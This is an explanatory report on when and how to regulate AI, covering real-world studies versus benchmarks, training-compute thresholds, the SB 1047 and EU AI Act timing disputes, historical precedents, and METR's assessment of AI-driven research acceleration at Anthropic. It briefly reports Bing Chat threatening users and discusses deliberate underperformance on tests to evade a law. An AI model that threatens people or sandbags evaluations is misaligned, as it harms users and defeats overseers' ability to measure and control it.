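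Washington State took another approach in a law it passed in March 2020, three months after NIST's demographic report. Companies that supply face recognition to public agencies must let outsiders test it for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. If a test finds such a difference, the company must make a plan to reduce it. A law like this can't become obsolete the way a fixed score can, but it leaves more to argue about afterwards.

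### From test scores to real work

A well-designed test can still be a poor guide to what happens when people use the technology. Bean and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three AI chatbots or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

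When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and did not always use the chatbots' correct suggestions. A regulator who approved the chatbots based on the 94.9% figure would have measured the wrong thing, because that figure doesn't show how well people do when they use the chatbots.

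Skilled workers can also get less from AI than a test suggests. In a 2025 METR study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so users' own estimates appear to be a poor substitute for timing their work.

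Both studies used models that are now far behind the best. When METR repeated its experiment with later tools, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. This probably understates AI's benefit, because many programmers had stopped submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Controlled studies of real work are slow, and when a technology improves quickly, it becomes hard to recruit a control group. But they are still the best check on whether a quick test measures anything that matters, so a government might run a few to validate the quick tests it repeats often.

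### Training compute as a proxy

Given these difficulties, lawmakers have often used a proxy for AI capability, much as export officials once used MTOPS for supercomputers. The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that larger training runs had been producing more capable models, which can do more harm, for example by automating hacking. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The paper recommends that regulators update compute thresholds over time and add other measures.

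When the European Union drafted its AI Act, training compute was a reasonably good proxy for a model's capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, then took 90% to 99% of the total compute, and using more compute in that stage consistently produced a stronger model. Measuring capability directly was harder, and still is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable evaluation among the unsolved problems.

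| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |

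Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The thresholds mostly determine which developers must assess their models, publish safety information and report incidents, so they neither ban the models above them nor establish that those below are safe.

The strongest evidence against the 10²⁶-operation threshold comes from Anthropic, a company it is meant to cover. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this count includes the later stages of training. One reply there points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

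Outsiders had assumed higher figures. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that four days earlier Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷. He was objecting to Anthropic's proposal to lower the limit to 10²⁵, which the company has favoured since June, out of concern that smaller developers would bear costs that richer laboratories could easily afford. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower limit might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

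Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to keep falling. But developers are also building more large models, so even a fixed threshold covers more of them each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would exclude some models with the capability it was meant to catch.

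Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which would cover any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. It suits a rule about whoever is in the lead, but not a rule about a particular danger, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for the dangerous task falls.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested it in November 2026 as one basis for shared limits. But it misses improvements from later training. According to figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Larsen, Lifland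 and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest.

Compute still works as a simple first filter if regulators can also act on test results for models below the threshold. The EU's AI Act allows this, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model poses none. California's law gives regulators no comparable power, but it requires a state agency to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies the law should cover as an open question, and presents the law mainly as a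 way to generate evidence for later rules. A developer that stays under 10²⁶ operations on every model would supply none of that evidence, however capable its models were.

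## Judging whether governance planning is premature

Anyone who says it is too early to plan for governing a technology has to show that starting later would be better, and uncertainty about the technology isn't enough to show that. Officials often hear this complaint while the technology's performance is still hard to measure.

### Speculation treated as fact

In the early 2000s, people made enormous promises about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across, and ethicists began to debate what society should do once those promises came true. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected to how many of these debates started. A writer begins with an "if", such as a brain implant that might one day let a machine read thoughts, and continues with a "then", such as an urgent need to protect mental privacy. Readers forget the "if" and worry about thought-reading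 as though it were on its way.

Nordmann gives the example of devices that let paralysed patients spell words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020, assuming progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that controlling a device by concentrating is not an early stage of reading thoughts, because thoughts have meaning and it was unclear whether scientists had made any progress towards locating them in the brain.

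The workshop's forecast was too early but not foolish. By 2023, experimental implants could turn attempted speech into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. Nordmann's distinction has also held up. These implants pick up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat, so an ethicist who had spent 2007 drafting rules for thought-reading would have prepared for the wrong device.

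Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, counted at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology, and judged most of this work too futuristic. Meanwhile, ethicists in the field mostly overlooked electrical stimulation deep in the brain, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease but could also alter their moods and even their personalities. Some editors had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores what else the same people could have worked on. They didn't show that ethicists would have turned to brain stimulation if they had stopped speculating, but any office with a small staff does face the trade-off they describe.

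Planning for a danger can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose planning costs $1 million and would reduce a possible loss of $1 billion by a tenth. The planning is worth paying for if the chance of the loss is above 1%. However, this calculation compares planning now with never planning. If the government could do the same work in five years and still be ready in time, it has little reason to start today, even if the danger is likely.

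Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, accepts part of the criticism. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would not call it applied ethics. This suggests that speculation can help a government decide what to study but is a poor basis for telling anyone what to do. In *Responsibility through Anticipation*, Urueña (2022) argues that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow, because people can examine how plausible and desirable an imagined future is without claiming to know that it will happen.

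Nordmann's own alternative, "vision assessment", is similar. It involves assessing how credible a promised technology is, whether it would solve an acknowledged problem, and how the promise is already affecting the present. Nordmann suggests that a practical sign that a scenario deserves attention is that someone is currently funding research based on it.

In 2007 Nordmann criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for urging people to consider that machines might reach human-level intelligence by 2050. Nordmann thought that being unable to rule something out was a bad reason to take it seriously. Less than twenty years later, some of the world's richest companies are trying to build such machines, and Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038. Nordmann's objection may still be fair, but anyone who calls planning premature should say when they will reconsider.

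### Designing rules for last year's technology

Funded research can also change direction while legislators are still drafting. Leicht's *A Moving Target* gives the EU's AI Act as an example. The Act's drafters first focused on AI systems built for particular uses. When general-purpose models became dominant, the drafters added rules for them, including a threshold based on training compute. Developers then began to get much of their improvement from letting models compute for longer while answering, which a threshold for training compute does not capture.

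Leicht makes the same criticism of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic later disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than this, which supports the point. But SB 53, which California enacted, uses the same number, so a badly aimed threshold alone isn't enough to judge whether a law is premature. The effects on companies above and below the threshold also matter.

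Waiting for the technology to settle may not work either. Leicht finds no signs that legislators could use in time to judge which kind of AI will last. Early signs are too vague, because companies can use the same chips for many kinds of model. The effects on jobs, growth or safety are clearer, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in capability, when it is too late to prepare.

Leicht therefore considers laws that apply only once a model passes some test, and doubts that they would work yet. If an expert panel judges when the condition is met, companies can't be sure whether the law covers them. Using a specific test gives developers a reason to train for it, or to make a model underperform to avoid the law. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

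Leicht concludes that nobody knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively, but opposed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws and supports transparency rules, whistleblower protection and outside testing. Leicht also wants people who work on AI policy to start again and find better designs. Leicht is therefore arguing against passing comprehensive rules now and for more planning.

### The dispute over evidence in California

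SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. In *The Timing of AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional), Dean Ball called the bill "simply premature". Its supporters mostly agreed that existing models didn't pose such dangers, and Ball thought legislators could write a better bill, preferably a federal one, once there was evidence of what the dangers were.

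Ball argued that waiting would be a mistake only if three things were all true:

- Models go from being nearly harmless to being able to cause a catastrophe in one leap.
- Those models are uncontrolled, because developers publish them openly or guard them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
- Policymakers remain indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap fairly believable and the rest unlikely. The federal government took sweeping control of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and Ball thought it could take similar control of AI companies just as quickly under the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry.

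The structure of this argument makes waiting look somewhat safer than it is. The three beliefs aren't independent, since a sudden leap also leaves officials less time to respond. If each belief has a 40% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is therefore higher than the 6.4% that independence would imply. And even an attentive legislature will act too late if a law takes longer to prepare than the danger takes to spread.

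Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. Training a model not to insult a group of people is fairly easy, but the model may still associate that group with worse things in ways that few tests detect.

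Past performance is also a weak guide to unprecedented accidents. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth launch, and nine successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), from an advocacy group that wanted stronger rules, points out that people can sometimes predict a first disaster without statistics. Geologists were reasonably confident that Mount St. Helens was about to erupt, although it had been quiet for over a century. But they understood volcanoes well, and the dispute over AI is partly about whether anyone has a comparable understanding of how it could cause a disaster.

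Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. They note that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies. This is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong, because honest sceptics would make it too.

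Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by prohibiting a release. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report accidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

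They list 15 such measures, including whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. They also explain why waiting alone may not produce the evidence. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they find because the documents could be used against them in court. A company with no duty to document risks therefore has a reason not to.

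Casper and colleagues probably understate the costs. They call the downside of registering a few extra models "practically negligible", which is plausible, but they give no estimate for all 15 measures together. In response to concerns about costs, they say the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work voluntarily. That argument is weaker for smaller companies, and the promises don't guarantee that the reports will be informative.

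The two sides are closer than the argument over SB 1047 suggests. The seventeen-author article calls for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, and Leicht supports transparency rules. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept to measures compatible with both positions. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. If SB 53's compute threshold turns out to be poorly set, the state will miss some reports and receive others it doesn't need. The same mistake in SB 1047 could have blocked a harmless model or left a dangerous one outside the ban.

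### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers, to manage risks systematically and meet other requirements. Technical standards are supposed to explain how to do this, but they were not ready, so the EU changed the dates when these duties apply.

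| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI designed to make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | Grace period ended 2 December 2026 |

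The EU's governments gave the amendment final approval on 29 June 2026, and it was in the Official Journal by 24 July, nine days before companies' original deadline. The law firm Garrigues (2026) calls this the very last minute. The amendment does not pause the whole Act, as the National Law Review stresses, and the rules for general-purpose models stayed in force.

According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish its work. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL adds that guidelines and national authorities had to be in place before enforcement began. Politicians also talked about competitiveness and reducing burdens. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time, because the real problem is that the Act demands too much.

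These explanations lead to different remedies. If the only problem was that the standards were late, the EU should have started them earlier or tied the deadline to their publication. If Raposo is right, companies will face the same excessive demands in December 2027, even with clearer guidance on how to meet them. The postponement doesn't show which explanation is right, though unfinished standards are enough to explain why the original date was unworkable.

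Some specialists had expected implementation to be the weak point. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in two rounds in mid-2024. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' technical details or scope. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so the survey may have missed companies' objections to the rules' scope.

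The planning was not premature under either reading, because employers and banks were already using such systems. The EU set the date for binding duties before it had prepared the means of complying with them. The new ban on abusive images, by contrast, took effect about four months after the amendment did. It prohibits developers from designing a system to do a specific task, and nobody had to agree on a technical standard for safe versions of such a system.

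### Four questions for a proposed plan

The critics and defenders of early rules rely on overlapping criteria, which a government can turn into four questions.

**Can planners name a specific task the technology would perform?** Nordmann asks what a promised device would do, and Leicht asks exactly what a law would regulate. If planners can describe only a general worry about a powerful technology, they should spend their time identifying a specific task.

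A government doesn't need to wait for a measurement if its plan would be the same at every plausible level of performance. For example, it might want incident reports whether a model turned out to be mediocre or extremely capable. But if it would ban the model in one case and promote it in the other, it should measure first or keep the plan provisional.

**Is the lead time longer than the warning time?** Lead time is how long a rule or institution takes to start working after the decision to create it. Warning time is the period between the first reliable sign of a capability and the moment a control must be working. A government can wait for that sign if the lead time is shorter than the warning time, but if it is longer, the control will start working too late.

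**How difficult and expensive would it be to revise the plan?** Officials can quickly discard a memo, but the EU needed a new regulation to change the dates in its AI Act. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had presumably spent some money sooner than necessary.

The answers for the cases above differ quite a lot.

| Plan | Task named? | Differs with performance? | Would waiting for a sign be too late? | Cost of revision |
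|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy rules for thought-reading implants, 2007 | Yes, but nobody knew how a device would do it | Yes | Probably not, since progress was slow and visible | Low while it was only a debate |
| SB 1047 | Partly, since it named harms more than tasks | Yes, especially the ban on release | Disputed | High |
| SB 53 | Partly | Not much | Disputed | Fairly low |
| EU high-risk duties | Yes, by use | Somewhat | Yes, the systems were already in use | High |

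By this test, detailed rules for thought-reading were premature in 2007, but SB 53 was not premature, because its reports are useful at almost any level of performance and a mistake is fairly easy to correct. SB 1047 is harder to judge. Its ban on release depended on facts nobody had in 2024, and a mistake would have been damaging, which supports Ball's case for waiting. But if the lead time is longer than the warning time, the evidence Ball wanted to wait for would come too late to use. No formula settles how to weigh these considerations, though the value of waiting described in real-options arguments disappears if the information arrives after the last useful date for a decision.

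### A law that arrives eleven months late

The timing question is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous hacking ability for the first time, and the legislature passes a law on open models that same day. If the law takes 18 months to start and open models catch up in seven, it arrives

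18 − 7 = 11 months late

or 12 months late if they catch up in six. Eighteen months is not an unusually slow start. The AI Act originally allowed two years between entering into force and applying its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, and the postponement has made that 40 months. Counting from the Commission's proposal in 2021, the Act will have taken seven years to reach full effect, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) expects in 2028.

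The calculation assumes that someone notices the ability at once, that passing the law takes no time, that closed models do no harm in the meantime, and that the average gap applies to this ability. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions change. It uses a gap of seven months, and its other figures are illustrative.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months late |
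| The legislature needs 6 months to pass the law | 17 months late |
| Testers find the ability 4 months before the closed model's release | 7 months late |
| Criminals can already misuse the closed model on its release | 18 months late |
| Officials can use emergency powers within 2 months | 5 months to spare |
| Preparation has cut the start-up time from 18 months to 6 | 1 month to spare |

Ball's case for waiting depends on something like the emergency row. It is strong if the government already has powers that suit the danger and officials are willing to use them on the first evidence. But seizing a company's computers is a drastic response to one worrying test result, so officials might well hesitate for more than five months. Ball also thought it unlikely that open developers would follow closed ones in releasing dangerous models. By Epoch AI's estimate, open developers keep publishing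 models about as good at hacking as the best closed models were half a year before, though this doesn't show that they have released a catastrophic one.

Delays in regulation matter more for open models than for most products. A company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one, so whatever developers publish during the 11 months stays available. Even a law passed on time may not help if it can't be enforced against the developer. Ball notes that a hostile foreign government is unlikely to care about a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

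A government that has no suitable emergency powers and can't shorten the 18 months would have to pass the law 11 months before anyone saw the first sign. By Ball's standard, that law would be premature. The government would commit itself to much less if, by then, it had only drafted the law and worked out which test result would justify passing it.

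## Acting before performance is known

A government that has to act before anyone can show what a technology does will sometimes get it wrong, so it needs to limit the harm from its mistakes. It can give a rule an end date. It can agree on a rule now that takes effect only after a particular observation. Or it can hire the people and collect the information it would need to regulate, and leave the rule for later.

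### A five-year ban on bombing from balloons

In 1849 Austrian forces besieging Venice sent paper balloons carrying explosives over the city. The balloons did little damage, and some drifted back and exploded over the Austrians. Balloons were not much better as weapons fifty years later, when governments met at The Hague to discuss the laws of war. In *Declaration (IV,1)*, signed on 29 July 1899, they agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons, "or by other new methods of a similar nature", for five years. The ban applied only in wars between countries that had accepted it, and lapsed if any other country joined the fighting.

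The five-year limit was the proposal of an American delegate, Captain William Crozier. Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) quotes Crozier's official report, which argued that nobody could use the balloons of the time accurately. Their explosives might kill people who had nothing to do with the war, with no practical advantage to the side that dropped them. But Crozier also expected the technology to improve, and a balloon that could hit a fortress would weaken both parts of this argument. (One later commentator wrote that Crozier had fought to make the ban permanent, and another that the American delegation was among the most active opponents of permanence. The proposal for a time limit fits the second account better.)

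The ban was easy to accept because most delegates saw no important military use for balloons. It expired in 1905, five years after ratification, and the next conference did not meet until 1907. By then engineers had built steerable airships, and aeroplanes were developing quickly. France, the leading air power, opposed renewing the ban. Germany had a significant fleet of airships, and Russia's programme was growing fast. Britain and the United States, which had almost no military aircraft, accepted the renewed declaration, as did 25 of the other 42 states. France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. Since the ban lapsed whenever a state that had not accepted it joined a war, it could hardly survive a war between the major powers.

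Crozier's time limit made governments reconsider the ban once they knew more. But by then each government also knew whether it stood to gain from airships, and those that did had a reason not to renew the ban. A short ban is easier to agree on partly because governments know they can decline to renew it.

The 1907 version had a different flaw. It was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place because of the First World War. The declaration is therefore still formally in force for its parties, which include the United States and China, although the US War Department announced in 1942 that it would not observe it. Its status has some practical importance again because Ukraine has attacked Russia with cheap balloons that carry explosives and GPS triggers, though neither country is a party. The Lieber Institute article, by the US military lawyer Ted Richard, urges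 the United States to withdraw formally. Drafters who tie a rule's expiry to an event should also set a date in case the event never happens.

At France's suggestion, the 1907 conference also amended the general ban on bombarding undefended towns to cover bombardment "by any means whatsoever". Because the ban applied whatever weapon was used, it covered airships and later bombers without anyone having to know how accurate they would be. According to a 1940 American army manual, it already achieved most of what the balloon declaration was for. It was weaker than the declaration because it allowed airships to bomb defended places, and neither rule stopped the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

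### When an end date helps

An end date matters most when legislators fail to act. Suppose the government in the worked example restricts the technology for a few years and then finds out whether it is dangerous. It should keep the restriction if the technology is dangerous and drop it otherwise, but sometimes the legislature deadlocks and passes nothing.

If the rule has an end date, deadlock removes the restriction. When the technology is dangerous, the loss is then 100 instead of 30, an extra 70. If the rule has no end date, deadlock keeps the restriction, which wastes 30 when the technology is safe. With a 20% chance of danger, the expected cost of deadlock is

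0.2 × 70 = 14 with an end date

0.8 × 30 = 24 without one

An end date is better here, and it stays better until the chance of danger reaches 30%, the same point at which restricting became better without a test.

This assumes deadlock is equally likely either way. At a 20% chance of danger, the end date loses its advantage if legislators are more than about 1.7 times as likely to deadlock over renewing a needed rule as over repealing an unneeded one. The balloon ban suggests this can happen, because steerable airships made bombing more dangerous but also gave the strongest air powers a reason to block renewal. Unneeded rules can also be hard to repeal, as when a 1997 law kept President Clinton from ending the speed limits on computer exports.

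### Strict rules that evidence can loosen

Biologists in the 1970s began with strict limits and relaxed them as they learned more, so the protection stayed in place until somebody decided to reduce it.

Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists join genetic material from different organisms. The Stanford biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues worried that disease-causing bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or that harmless microbes might acquire genes that cause cancer. The equipment fit on a laboratory bench, and many of the laboratories were in cities. In 1974 the group published a letter asking scientists to pause such research voluntarily until they had dealt with the risks, and most complied. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and proposed a way to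 assess the risks and contain the experiments, and that in June 1976 their proposals became the basis of official guidelines for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

For experiments that seemed more dangerous, the guidelines required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The danger rankings were mostly educated guesses, since nobody had seen a recombinant organism make anyone ill.

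Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH ran the best-known test of the guesses and published it in *Science* in 1979. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into a weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Then they fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. If the bacteria could pass on a working virus, the mice would develop antibodies to it. Mice that received bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. The researchers could infect mice by injection when they joined two copies end to end and carried them in a virus that infects bacteria, but far less efficiently than with polyoma itself.

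The NIH had already relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, a few months before this paper appeared. It relied as much on expert opinion as on measurement, including the judgement of specialists who had met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and thought the laboratory strain very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The agency relaxed the guidelines several more times, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. The paper's experiments therefore helped to justify a change that was already under way.

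The NIH could also adjust its rules more easily than the governments at The Hague could adjust theirs, because it set the conditions for its own grants and did not need rival powers to agree. But because the rules were conditions on grants, companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow them.

The main criticism is that scientists asked too narrow a question. The Asilomar organisers set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, so participants mostly discussed accidental infection. The historian Susan Wright later argued that scientists had reduced a broad dispute about controlling genetic engineering to a technical one about the hazards of a weakened *E. coli* strain. The polyoma experiment was good evidence about those hazards, but it could not show how a government might use the same techniques to make a weapon. If officials loosen a rule because of a test,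 they should do so only for the danger it examined.

Issues in Science and Technology adds that almost everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist, and that the public had a larger part in the final rules than most accounts suggest. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research. A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, and the city threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. Cambridge adopted an ordinance in February 1977, after residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements.

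This took about eight months. Cambridge later became one of the world's main biotechnology centres, so its rules evidently didn't drive the industry away. Having Harvard and MIT in the city was probably a bigger reason for its success than the rules were.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment is a rule or promise that takes effect only when a specified condition, the trigger, is met. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the developer will not release it without particular safeguards. People who disagree about whether a model will ever be that capable can still agree on what to do if it is. Until the trigger is met, the commitment requires little beyond testing and whatever preparation the response needs. It fails if nobody can tell whether the trigger has been met, or if the response takes too long to start.

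Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company sets out how it will handle the dangers of more capable models, provides a recent test. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the July 2026 version of the policy has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
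- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The evidence on this kind of risk had been weak earlier in the year. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model. METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

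In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The estimates below come from that assessment and the August report, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa describe them.

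| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| One of Anthropic's leading indicators in August, by METR's calculation | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

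METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. METR also guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had done so, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected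 from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### What went wrong with the measurement

The threshold is 2, and the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so this measurement can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The policy doesn't specify which end of the interval has to reach the threshold. Assuming the interval stays proportional to the estimate, the commitment would take effect at an estimate of about 1.4 if the upper end has to reach 2, but only at about 2.5 if the lower end does.

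The requirement that AI be the cause adds to the uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A strict reader could say that AI hasn't yet doubled the pace. Anthropic's wording requires only that the doubling be "plausibly" due to AI. That standard is easier to meet and probably wiser, because nobody can separate the causes precisely.

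Outsiders could hardly check any of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace. Data on Anthropic's unreleased models made that reading hard to defend. METR saw those data, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The public still learned METR's main conclusions and how much evidence was missing, because METR was free to disclose both. This arrangement is much better than a company evaluating itself in private, but it is a weak basis for a law under which a company might contest the result.

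The measurement was also slow for something changing so fast. About twelve weeks passed between METR's arrival and its report. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the earlier rate, they made about as much progress in that time as they used to in 24 weeks. Later that month, Kinniment and colleagues found that such measurements are getting harder.

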